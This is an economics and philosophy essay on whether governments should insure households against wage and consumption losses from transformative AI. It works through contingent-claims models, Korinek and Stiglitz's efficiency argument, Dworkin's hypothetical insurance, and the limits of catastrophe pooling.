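# Insurance against economic losses from transformative AI: the missing-market argument and the record of public catastrophe insurance

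## The loss at issue and the argument for insuring it

Insurance against economic losses from transformative AI is a proposal to compensate households whose pay falls because machines take over their work. Transformative AI is AI that can do most economically valuable work, with effects on output and wages at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. Most economists who study such a transition expect it to speed up growth. Many also expect workers' share of income to fall, perhaps so far that households with little besides their wages would consume less even though the economy was richer. Almost nobody can buy a policy that pays out in that event. The missing-market argument is that government should therefore provide the cover.

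Definitions of "transformative" AI vary. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reserve the word for AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They also quote an older definition by the philanthropic analyst Holden Karnofsky, which requires only a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The broader definition is enough for questions of insurance, since a household can lose its livelihood long before AI outperforms people at every task.

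### How output can rise while pay falls

In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, firms make output Y from physical capital K and a cognitive input S. The cognitive input combines human work H with AI:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and ω measures how easily AI replaces people. When ω is negative, human work remains a bottleneck no matter how much AI is added, and workers keep a stable share of income. When ω is positive, AI can do the work alone, and labour's share moves in the long run with (H/S)^ω. Because the supply of AI grows faster than the supply of human work, H/S and labour's share both shrink towards zero.

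Workers can become richer even as their share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 53. If AI raises output to 150 and cuts labour's share to 40%, workers receive 60, though the owners of capital gain more. If the share drops to 20% at the same output, workers receive 30, which is 43% less than before. The case for insurance rests mainly on outcomes like the second, in which workers' income falls.

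Displacement means a fall in a household's earnings, or in its share of total consumption, because AI does work the household used to be paid for. The consumption loss is the part of that fall that savings, investment income and benefits don't cover. Those buffers are small for most people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Growiec and colleagues cite US values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public company shares, so profits from AI would flow first to a small group.

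### How insurance works

An insurance contract exchanges a small certain payment, the premium, for a large payment if a stated event happens. If households each consume $50,000 a year and face a 1% chance of falling to $20,000, the average loss per household is $300. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a household's well-being, as economists commonly assume, each household would pay up to about $456 to eliminate the risk. The $156 difference is the gain from insurance, and it has to cover the insurer's expenses and profit. The contract also needs a trigger, a measurable condition for payment. If the trigger only roughly tracks buyers' own losses, some people lose their income and receive nothing, a mismatch called basis risk.

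The insurer can make the promise because it pools many risks. If the households' misfortunes are unrelated, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $3 million, and the number will rarely differ much from that. Pooling works less well when losses arrive together. For n households whose losses have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). Adding households shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first. One event that struck 3,000 of the 10,000 households would cost $90 million, thirty times the expected annual claims. Insurers protect themselves by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance, from companies that hold risks in other places and lines of business. Reinsurance helps only if those other risks do not produce large losses at the same time.

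Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of people at higher risk to buy more cover. A translator who has watched her agency test a new system has more reason to buy a displacement policy than a colleague whose clients insist on human work, and the insurer may be unable to tell them apart. So it raises the price, the safer customers leave, and the price has to rise again. Another problem is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care to avoid the loss. A worker with generous cover has less reason to retrain or accept a new job at lower pay.

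### Measured effects up to late 2026

Demand for work has not collapsed across the US labour market. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. These totals do not separate the effects of AI from other causes. AI investment also helped manufacturing add 13,000 jobs that month.

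Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment in their sample grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in the other occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It grew mainly because firms hired fewer young people. Base pay did not adjust.

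Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, it weakens once they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, a pattern one would not expect if interest rates or remote work were the cause.

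Other studies reached different results. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump relative to earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the finding. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with heavy AI use, concentrated among low earners. This is nearly the reverse of the payroll finding, in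 which jobs adjusted and pay did not, and the two have not been reconciled. On current evidence, AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start their careers, and its effect on wages is unsettled.

Labour's share of income is at a record low, and commentators often cite it as a sign of AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), that puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

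The decline is much older than generative AI, however. S&P Global (2026) gives average labour shares of 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s, against 55.5% since the start of 2020. Economists at the New York Fed (2026) found that the fall after the Covid pandemic followed much the same pattern over the business cycle as in earlier periods. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, corrects for the recent surge in customs duties and finds no decline in labour's share since ChatGPT appeared. The record low is therefore poor evidence that AI is displacing workers, but it does mean that workers would enter any AI transition with a smaller share of income than their parents had.

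### Expected effects

Forecasts vary far more than the measurements. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares the US government's budget projections, assumes that AI will add only 0.1 percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) starts from those projections and adds four scenarios for the next thirty years. Productivity in the table is total factor productivity, the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital.

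| Scenario of Dynan and colleagues | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who receives the extra income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains for all | 0.5 point | None | Everyone, in proportion to existing income |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 point | None | The top fifth of earners |
| Lost jobs and new jobs | 0.5 point | 2% | The top fifth of earners |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth |

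In the harshest scenario, unemployment ends up 2 percentage points higher and the share of adults in the labour force 4 percentage points lower. Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, which they say would be exceedingly difficult. They also leave out some gentler possibilities, such as AI helping less skilled workers most and so narrowing inequality.

Even the permanent-displacement scenario falls well short of transformative AI. It removes about one worker in seventeen, whereas AI able to do most economically valuable work could threaten the pay of the majority. Economists have models of that case but no track record. Growiec and colleagues expect labour's share of income to fall steeply once AI can replace people in all essential tasks. They acknowledge that AI's economic effects so far have disappointed outside a few uses such as coding, which they attribute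 to slow adoption and the reorganisation that firms must carry out first. Industry leaders also disagree. Fairlie and Wu cite a 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and a statement by Sam Altman of OpenAI that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

### The argument in five premises

The missing-market argument runs as follows.

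1. AI could sharply cut the consumption of many households.
2. With complete markets people would have cover against this loss, so the lack of cover is inefficient.
3. The loss is of a kind that insurance can cover.
4. Existing assets and private insurers do not supply the cover.
5. A government can supply it at a cost below its benefit.

The conclusion is that governments should set up public cover in advance.

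Premise 1 concerns a possible loss, so the calm in the employment figures does not refute it. The figures do affect the probability that a buyer or a government should assign to the loss, and therefore the fair premium. They also matter for timing, because insurance has to start while the outcome is still uncertain. Once everyone knows who has lost, the winners gain nothing by joining the pool. Paying the losers at that point is redistribution, which may be justified on other grounds.

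Premise 2 depends on the idealisation of complete markets, in which people can buy a contingent claim on every possible event in advance. A contingent claim is a contract that pays only if a stated event happens, such as "labour's share falls below 30% by 2040". Markets are incomplete when some claims are not for sale. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have used the complete-markets benchmark to analyse workers whom AI displaces. The benchmark supports an argument from efficiency, which is stronger than an appeal to fairness. If households would pay more for cover than it costs to provide, selling it could make both buyers and sellers better off, and its absence is inefficient.

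The remaining premises connect that ideal to an actual programme. Premise 3 could fail if nobody can tell a loss that AI caused from an ordinary layoff, or if too many people lose at once for anyone to pay them. Premise 4 could fail if households can protect themselves by holding shares in the companies that would profit. Premise 5 is necessary because a missing market does not prove that government can do better. Whatever stops private insurers, such as adverse selection, may also stop a public one. Public cover also has its own costs, chiefly deadweight cost, which is the output lost through the taxes, administration and waste that a transfer involves. In the example of the 10,000 households, a public scheme with such costs above $156 per household would leave them worse off than having no insurance.

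This cover differs from liability insurance for AI, which has attracted more attention from insurers and policymakers. Liability insurance pays on behalf of a developer or user whose system has harmed someone, for example through faulty advice or copyright infringement, and the victim must usually show that the other party was at fault. A worker whose employer replaces her with software that works as promised has no such claim, because nobody has wronged her. Insurers are also withdrawing from AI liability. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, and that the remaining specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. CSIS attributes much of the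 problem to insurers' inability to see how their customers use AI, and to the chance that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. Displacement cover would face similar obstacles, but a public backstop for developers' liability, under which government pays losses above the level that private insurers carry, would not compensate people whose only loss was their pay.

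## What complete insurance markets would do for displaced workers

Premise 2 combines a prediction that people would buy insurance against displacement if it were sold with a judgement that the lack of such insurance is inefficient. A small model is enough to check the prediction. The judgement is harder to defend because whether an outcome counts as inefficient can depend on whether we assess it before or after we know who the winners are.

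### Contingent claims

In the early 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu extended the theory of competitive markets to an uncertain future by changing the definition of a good. Debreu (1983), in *Economics under uncertainty*, defines a good by its physical features, its date and place of delivery, and an event on which delivery depends. A loaf of bread to be delivered in Boston in 2035 only if AI has displaced most workers is then a different good from one to be delivered only if it has not, and each has its own price today. In the resulting economy, as Magill and Quinzii (2023) describe it, people trade claims to all such goods at an initial date. The standard results about competitive markets carry over, so under the usual assumptions no other allocation of claims could make every person better off.

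Trading each good separately for each possible future would take an impractical number of markets. With 1,000 goods and two possible futures, people would need 2,000. *The Role of Securities in the Optimal Allocation of Risk-bearing* (Arrow, 1964) shows that 1,002 are enough. In two of these markets, people buy securities in advance, each of which pays one unit of money if a particular future arrives and nothing otherwise. Once they know which future has arrived, they buy goods in the other 1,000, which are ordinary markets. This works only if people can work out in advance what goods would cost in each future.

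Debreu admitted that "there are no markets for the commodities as defined here" and defended the idea as a fruitful hypothesis.

### An economy with two futures

Suppose that households as a group earn 70 and the owners of AI earn 30. There is a 10% chance that AI raises total output from 100 to 150, in which case households get 52.5 and owners get 97.5. The model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has the same pattern during the transition.

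Both groups have a constant relative risk aversion, a common measure of how strongly people dislike proportional swings in consumption, of 2. Their well-being from consuming c is −1/c, so an extra unit is worth 1/c². Someone who consumes half as much values an extra unit four times as highly.

Before any trade, the two groups value consumption after displacement very differently. To get one more unit in that state, households would give up this much in the ordinary state:

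(0.1/0.9) × (70/52.5)² = 0.198

Owners would part with a unit in that state for only

(0.1/0.9) × (30/97.5)² = 0.011

Any price between the two makes both groups better off, so they trade until their valuations meet at a common price q. Write h₁ and h₂ for households' consumption in the ordinary state and after displacement, and o₁ and o₂ for owners'. Then

(1/9)(h₁/h₂)² = (1/9)(o₁/o₂)² = q

Therefore h₂/h₁ equals o₂/o₁. The two groups' consumption totals 100 in the ordinary state and 150 after displacement, so each group's consumption rises by half, and q = (1/9)(1/1.5)² = 4/81, or about 0.049.

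The last step is the budget. What households consume must be worth the same, at market prices, as what they earn:

h₁ + q·h₂ = 70 + 52.5q

Putting in h₂ = 1.5h₁ and q = 4/81 gives h₁ = 72.59/1.074 = 67.6, and so h₂ = 101.4. Owners consume the rest.

| | Ordinary state (90%) | After displacement (10%) | Equally good steady consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households, no trade | 70 | 52.5 | 67.7 |
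| Households, with trade | 67.6 | 101.4 | 69.9 |
| Owners, no trade | 30 | 97.5 | 32.2 |
| Owners, with trade | 32.4 | 48.6 | 33.5 |

The last column converts each gamble into the constant level of consumption that the group would find just as good. Trade is worth about 3% of consumption to households and 4% to owners.

Households pay 2.4 in the ordinary state, about 3.4% of their earnings, and receive 48.9 after displacement. The premium is less than half the actuarially fair one of 5.4. Owners accept this because they pay out only when they are rich and a unit is worth little to them. An ordinary insurer can be ruined by an event that makes all its customers claim at once, but here the same event enriches the owners who pay the claims, so the contract doesn't rely on pooling risk. In effect, households have bought a fixed share of the economy, and their payout is far more than the 17.5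 needed to replace their lost pay.

The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If owners tolerated risk better than households, they would keep more of the boom. But HET Website's *Equilibrium with State-Contingent Markets* shows that two risk-averse traders both share in any swing in total output, at least when they agree on the odds. Households would then consume less after displacement only if the whole economy had shrunk. Disagreement about the odds would hurt households more. If owners put the chance of displacement at 30% while households still put it at 10%, owners want more consumption in that state for themselves. The price of cover rises from 0.049 to 0.085, and households end up with about 77.7 after displacement, which is still more than the 70 they started with.

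### Compensation as a matter of efficiency

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) imagine that people can buy insurance "behind the veil of ignorance", before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. When an innovation arrives, the winners' contracts oblige them to compensate the losers, so progress makes everybody better off and nobody has a reason to resist it. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore treat compensation as a question of economic efficiency. They argue that politicians who oppose it in the name of free markets misunderstand what an ideal free market would do. In their 2018 conference slides, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, they add that anyone who believes in efficient allocations should welcome policies that emulate the missing markets.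 Without such insurance, people may have reason to resist progress. In the model of *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), households that cannot hedge displacement have an incentive to veto AI development.

They judge efficiency ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome. By that test the contract in the example is a clear gain, since both sides would sign it. The payment of 48.9 also makes owners poorer ex post, after displacement has happened, without adding to output.

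The earlier households sign, the more the contract protects them. If the two groups traded when displacement had a 1% chance, households would consume 104.6 after it happened. They would consume 101.4 if the chance were 10%, 84 at 50%, and 60 at 90%. Once displacement is certain, the contract adds nothing to the 52.5 they would have earned anyway. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers suffer their first real loss when the chance of AI stops being negligible, because cover then becomes expensive. A perfect market would have had to open before then, and possibly before anyone could define AI precisely enough to write it into a contract.

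Their veil also hides which group people will join, whereas households in the example know that they are households and are unsure only about AI. People behind the veil would want to insure against ending up in the poorer group, even in ordinary times. The argument would then justify evening out incomes in general, whether or not AI contributed to the gap. Someone defending cover for displacement in particular does better to start from what people know about themselves today.

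Another limitation is that Debreu's definition requires an event outside the traders' control, and owners have some control over how fast AI advances. The arrival of AI adds 67.5 to their consumption without the contract but only 16.2 with it, so the contract removes about three-quarters of their reward. Korinek and Stiglitz list this weakened incentive among the reasons full insurance may be infeasible.

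### Falling wages as an inefficiency

A pecuniary externality is a side effect of one person's decision on other people through prices. For example, a new bakery hurts the old bakery by driving down the price of bread. Economists usually ignore such effects because the old bakery's loss is a gain to people who buy bread.

Korinek and Stiglitz show that the same cancelling-out happens when machines replace workers. Firms produce output from capital K, human labour H and machine labour M, and the machines are perfect substitutes for people:

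Y = F(K, H + M)

They assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output. Wages and the return on capital then use up the whole product:

(H + M)F_L + K·F_K = F

F_L is the extra output from one more unit of labour, which equals the wage, and F_K is the same for capital. Adding one more unit of M changes both sides. Output rises by F_L, which is exactly what the new machine earns, so everything else must sum to zero:

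(H + M)F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

The first term is the fall in pay for existing labour, and the second is the equal rise in the return on capital. With a standard production function, 100 units each of labour and capital, and a 70% labour share, one extra machine adds 0.70 to output and earns that amount. Human workers lose 0.21, which goes to owners of capital.

The fall in wages wastes nothing, but it is inefficient because of who bears it. Before trade in the example, households valued a unit of consumption after displacement at 0.198 and owners at 0.011, an eighteenfold difference. A fall in wages in that state therefore takes units from people who value them highly and gives them to people who value them much less. With complete markets, both groups value the unit at 0.049, and the contract already covers any harm from a small shift between them. Without these markets, the same price change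 causes a real loss of well-being. Whether that justifies government intervention depends on further results, which come later.

How much workers lose depends on which other inputs are scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if firms can add capital as easily as machines, wages may not fall, although labour's share of income goes to zero. Wages fall permanently when production also needs an input in fixed supply, such as land, and the owners of that input collect the gains.

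### Whether an imaginary contract justifies a real transfer

Nobody signed the contract in the example, so the hardest question for premise 2 is why a contract that people would have signed should bind them now. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin developed the fullest answer as part of his theory of equality of resources. He distinguishes option luck, the result of gambles that people chose to take, from brute luck, which they could not have anticipated or avoided. He then asks what cover against bad brute luck people would have bought if they had equal wealth and knew how luck was distributed but not how it would treat them. Under his scheme, the state pays victims what the average person's policy would have paid and collects the premiums as taxes, as Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* explains. Dworkin applied the same idea to low earning power, in effect describing the welfare state as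 a kind of insurance, according to Pomona College's *Dworkin and the Social Safety Net* (2023).

The philosopher Andrew Williams defends this device in Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, a two-part debate, and sets out Dworkin's argument for it. Suppose that everyone faces the same risk of a disabling disease at forty. If nobody knows who will fall ill, the community should make sure that people can buy as much insurance as they choose. If everyone does know, no insurer will cover those who are certain to fall ill, except at a price that makes the policy pointless. Dworkin sees no moral difference between these situations, and holds that in the second the community should still tax and pay out as if the insurance had been on sale. On this view, a displaced translator in 2035 has a claim to the coverage the average person would have bought when everyone faced the same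 risk.

A hypothetical insurance purchase creates no obligation. Pomona College (2023) imagines someone in this position protesting, "I never exercised any options!" In Dworkin's theory, the obligation comes from an earlier principle, that a community owes its members equal concern, and the imaginary insurance market only determines how much they are owed. Setting the amount this way has the advantage of limiting help to what people would have thought worth paying for, so a society need not spend without limit on losses that money barely relieves. But the imaginary market gives a taxpayer who rejects the principle of equal concern no reason to change his mind.

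Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, objects that this reasoning would justify too much. From behind the veil, a sensible person would also insure against kidney failure, so the same reasoning would oblige people with two healthy kidneys to give one up, which hardly anyone accepts. Mankiw asks why an imaginary contract should override people's right to the fruits of their labour if it cannot override their right to their organs. There is a partial answer in the model of machine labour. When a machine lowers wages, the 0.21 that goes to existing capital is a windfall that its owners did no work for, whereas somebody built the machine that earns the 0.70. Mankiw's principle applies much more strongly to the machine's earnings than to the windfall, so even someone who accepts it could support a smaller transfer.

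Other critics share Dworkin's concern for equality but reject insurance as the way to measure it. Fleurbaey (2007), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, argues that a society should judge a distribution as an observer who already knew everyone's fate would. Insurance buyers don't know their fate, and they move money towards the futures in which extra money would benefit them most. Suppose that each doubling of a woman's consumption adds the same amount to her well-being, and that an accident would halve that amount. With fairly priced cover, she would plan to consume half as much with the accident as without it, so the accident would leave her worse off in money as well as in health. Fleurbaey concludes that insurance works for losses of replaceable property, such as fire and theft, but works badly for damage to people's talents or productivity.

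Displacement falls between these categories. A worker who loses her job and stops working has lost income, which resembles losing property. One who works longer hours for lower pay is closer to Fleurbaey's problem case. But he is most critical of policies that people would have bought before birth, because nobody ever enjoys the security they provide. He gives more weight to choices that people make and then live with for years. Workers today do live with the risk of displacement, and a promise of cover would be worth something to them even if they never lost their jobs to AI. Fleurbaey also thinks his approach easily justifies compulsory insurance, and he does not conclude that governments should do less.

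Michael Otsuka argues that insurance leaves the unlucky envying the lucky, which a theory of equal resources ought not to accept. He imagines an incurable illness that strikes at random, and then the discovery of a cheap cure that everyone can insure for. He says the cure surely brings society closer to equality, even though people faced equal risks all along. Dworkin replied that equality means being "equally situated with respect to risk", and that the cure preserved this equality without improving it. Williams adds that Otsuka may be right that the world with the cure is fairer in some sense, but that a theory about how a community should act need not treat a misfortune nobody could relieve as the community's fault. The dispute matters less for lost pay than for blindness or mental illness, because money can replace lost pay, and in the example there is more money to go round.

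In Otsuka's other example, shipwrecked people are about to divide an island by auction, and each has drawn a random pile of clamshells to use as money. He argues that if a fair chance to insure against a small pile were enough for fairness, the unequal piles would be acceptable, but Dworkin thought that unequal money at the start would make the auction unfair. People would also enter contracts over AI with unequal wealth. In the AI example, the owners keep nearly a third of the economy in both states, whether or not they should have had it in the first place. Dworkin's market, in which everyone starts with equal wealth, would reduce that share if there were few owners.

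Some philosophers would drop the insurance device and give people more. Philippe Van Parijs argues for an unconditional income, according to Metapsychology's *Dworkin and His Critics*. *Equality of resources, risk, and the ideal market* traces Dworkin's markets back to Debreu's ideal market and concludes that this market, taken seriously, implies a high safety net. These positions support transfers to displaced workers on grounds of fairness, but they don't support the claim that the missing market makes compensation efficient.

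That claim is strongest for a commitment that a government makes before displacement happens, and it requires a premium. In the example, owners come out ahead because they receive 2.4 in the ordinary state. If the government taxed them 48.9 after displacement and gave them nothing beforehand, their position would be worth 31.2 in steady consumption, against 32.2 with no scheme, so they would refuse it. A policy that copied the missing market would pay owners before any displacement, perhaps through lower taxes on capital now in exchange for higher ones if wages collapse. A policy that only taxes the winners may still be right, but part of it is redistribution, which its defenders need to justify on grounds of fairness.

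## Which AI losses anyone could insure

Premise 3 is that insurance can cover displacement losses. Displacement fails the usual actuarial test, which requires losses that are limited in size, largely unrelated to one another and common enough for an insurer to estimate the odds. Mass displacement would be enormous, would affect millions of people together and has no close precedent. Gollier (2005), in *Some Aspects of the Economics of Catastrophe Risk Insurance*, considers this test too narrow. Lloyd's of London once insured against the capture of the Loch Ness monster, yet nobody sells cover against divorce, which is common enough to measure. He calls a risk uninsurable only if no transfer of it would benefit both buyer and seller. By that definition, whether displacement is insurable depends mostly on whether someone will still be able to pay when households suffer losses.

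### What pooling can remove

Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied how insurers can pool risk by trading parts of their portfolios with one another. Suppose that participant r ends up with y_r and gets well-being u_r from it. Once no further trade could benefit everyone, k_r·u_r′(y_r) must be equal for all participants, where u_r′ is the value of one more unit and the constants k_r reflect what each participant brought to the market. The holdings must also add up to the total, x. Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, explains that these conditions make every y_r depend on x alone. An insurer therefore ends up with the same amount whether a terrible year hits its own portfolio or a rival's.

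A fall in the total itself does not disappear. Participants divide it according to the rule

dy_r/dx = T_r / (T_1 + … + T_n)

where T_r is a participant's risk tolerance, the inverse of absolute risk aversion. Those who tolerate risk better bear more. In the 70/30 economy, where households earn 70 and the owners of AI earn 30 before displacement, each group's risk tolerance is half its consumption. Households with a contract consume about two-thirds of the total, so they take about two-thirds of any change in it, upwards or downwards.

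Insurance can undo the harm to the losers from a redistributive shock, which changes who receives output without lowering the total. When an aggregate shock lowers total output, insurance can only spread the loss. AI could cause either kind of shock, depending on what happens to output and where the gains go. The table shows what domestic households and owners would earn in four outcomes before any transfer.

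| Outcome | Households and owners at home | Private insurance | Government | International pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output rises to 150, and owners at home gain | 52.5 and 97.5 | Works if insurers hold assets that gain from AI | Can tax the gainers | Adds little |
| Output rises to 150, and the gains go abroad | 52.5 and 30 | Works if insurers hold foreign AI assets | Can tax only what it can reach | Works if the gaining countries join early and stay |
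| Output falls to 80 | 56 and 24 | Covers local damage at best | Can borrow and share out the loss | Helps if only some countries lose |
| Extinction or the collapse of law | Nothing that anyone can claim | None | Can only lower the odds beforehand | Can only lower the odds beforehand |

### Losses that someone else gains from

When output rises and the owners live in the same country as the households, a transfer of 17.5 restores households to 70 and leaves owners with 80, up from the 30 they started with. Even if half the money were wasted, owners would pay 35 and keep 62.5.

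A private insurer could not make this payment from ordinary reserves. Cutler and Zeckhauser's *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* (1999) uses "cataclysm" for events that strain the reserves of the world's insurers, with a threshold of $5 billion. In an economy the size of the United States, a loss of 17.5% of output is more than $5 trillion a year. Insurers would have to pass the risk to people who gain from AI, such as shareholders in AI companies.

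Workers who build AI gain from it, as do shareholders. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, these workers' pay rises faster than output, while the pay of workers whom AI replaces falls. If one company has a monopoly on AI, a tax on its profits would at first raise too little to make up the replaced workers' losses, so the government would also have to tax the workers who build AI. Later, the tax on profits would be enough. The tax rate needed just to keep the replaced workers at their old consumption first rises, then falls as the economy outgrows the fixed sum they need. These taxes do no economic damage in the model because people work the same hours whatever the rate, but real taxes would do some.

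Most countries do not host a leading AI developer, and their losses would be harder to insure. If all of the gain of 67.5 goes abroad, national income falls from 100 to 82.5, and restoring households to 70 would leave domestic owners with 12.5. The world is richer, but for this country the shock is an aggregate loss. Even complete domestic insurance markets would cover only about a quarter of households' loss, with households paying a premium of 0.8 in the ordinary state and receiving 4.6 after displacement. Growiec and colleagues point out that residents would be in the same position if autonomous AI systems kept the income.

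The example is deliberately severe, with 45% of output leaving the country. If less than a third had left, national income would still have risen, and the government could have compensated households from domestic gains. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, models a country such as the United Kingdom that pays foreign companies for AI. He sets the payments at about an eighth of output, which he regards as a floor, and estimates that they could reach a quarter or, in the extreme, nearly half. In his model, foreigners also gradually buy up the country's capital, so the domestic gains shrink too. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, likewise treat AI as an imported input and find that it can lower real wages and national welfare even as it makes firms more efficient.

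A government can try to tax the foreign gainers. In Wossnig's model, taxes on corporate profits, robots and computing largely miss the payments that go abroad. Only a levy at source reaches them, meaning a tax on revenue that foreign companies earn in the country or on licence fees as they leave it. More than a dozen countries already have digital services taxes of this kind, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes such a tax on American companies. His legal basis was uncertain, because the Supreme Court had struck down his earlier country-by-country tariffs in February, but a country that depends on exports to the United States might not want to risk the tariff.

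An international pool would avoid the need to tax foreigners against their government's will. Countries would agree now that those that gain will pay those that lose, and with world output at 150 there would be enough for everyone. But Borch warned in 1962 that participants who trade at a going price will not in general reach the best division of risk, so they have to negotiate. Gollier adds that such treaties require long-term commitment. Mahul (2003), in *Efficient Risk Sharing within a Catastrophe Insurance Pool*, finds that when a pool may be unable to pay every claim, risk is shared efficiently only among the members who choose to stay after the disaster. A country that had just captured much of the world's AI income would have the strongest reason to leave, and the remaining members would then have little except losses to share.

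### Losses that nobody gains from

Output could also fall, for example if investors lost faith in AI companies and set off a financial crash, or if an AI system helped cause a pandemic. If total output drops to 80 and everyone loses a fifth, households have 56 and owners 24. Complete markets would then produce no contracts, because neither group values extra consumption after the disaster more than the other does. If the whole loss fell on households, leaving them with 50, a contract would bring them up to about 55 and take owners from 30 to about 25, but total output would still be 80.

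Governments often take on risks that private insurers refuse, and the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the classic justification in 1970. A private investor who bears a large risk demands extra compensation for it. If the state spreads the same risk over all taxpayers, each bears a tiny share, and the total extra compensation they would need is almost zero. Hochrainer and Pflug (2009), in *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments*, write the result as a limit. If n taxpayers each carry X/n of a risk X, and π_n is what each would pay to avoid the uncertainty, then n·π_n tends to zero as n grows. This is because π_n shrinks roughly with the square of the share, so doubling the number of taxpayers roughly halves n·π_n.

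For example, suppose 100 million households each consume $50,000 and have the same aversion to risk as people in the 70/30 economy. Together they face a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, or $10 each. The uncertainty costs each household about a fiftieth of a cent on top of the average loss, or about $18,000 for the whole country. If the loss is instead the 17.5% fall in national income from the second outcome, each household loses $8,750. That loss is 875 times as large, but the uncertainty costs about 900,000 times as much, roughly $16 billion. This adds almost a fifth to the average loss of $87.5 billion. Sharing the loss among more taxpayers does not reduce that average loss.

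Foldes and Rees, in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, conclude that the theorem applies only in extremely restricted circumstances. It requires that a public project's returns be independent of people's other income, and that each person's share of them shrink toward zero as the population grows. Public cover against an AI-driven slump breaks both conditions. Claims would arrive as taxpayers' incomes fell, and a larger population would not dilute each person's share, because each additional working taxpayer would also be another worker to insure.

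A government's ability to cover disaster losses depends partly on how large they are relative to what its taxpayers can pay. Hochrainer and Pflug compare the 2002 floods in Germany, which caused about €9.2 billion in direct damage, with Hurricane Mitch, which caused about $2 billion in Honduras. Germany raised more money than it needed, mainly through taxes. In Honduras, the damage came to about $320 per person and more than half the population lived below the poverty line, so a similar tax was not feasible.

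Ghesquiere and Mahul (2007), in *Sovereign Natural Disaster Insurance for Developing Countries*, put the same point in a formula. A government that holds reserves against disaster faces a cost per taxpayer, beyond the average loss, of

s·z·σ·√ρ

where s is the cost of tying up a dollar in reserves, z is larger the less willing the government is to run short, and σ and ρ are the spread and correlation of losses, as in the earlier formula for pooling. Population does not appear, because this is the limit for a very large country. When ρ is zero the cost vanishes, as Arrow and Lind said. When ρ is high, as it would be in a slump that hit most workers, the state faces the same obstacle as a private pool.

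A state still has advantages. It can compel people to contribute, and Cutler and Zeckhauser note that it can spread losses over time and beyond the people who invest in financial markets. Borrowing moves part of the loss to later years, which helps if output recovers, although Ghesquiere and Mahul warn that heavily indebted countries may be unable to borrow after a disaster. Countries can also share losses with one another. *Pooling natural catastrophe risks in a community* describes a facility that insures Caribbean states against disasters. Its members' losses tend to coincide, so it buys reinsurance from outside the region. A worldwide AI disaster would leave no unaffected region to provide that reinsurance.

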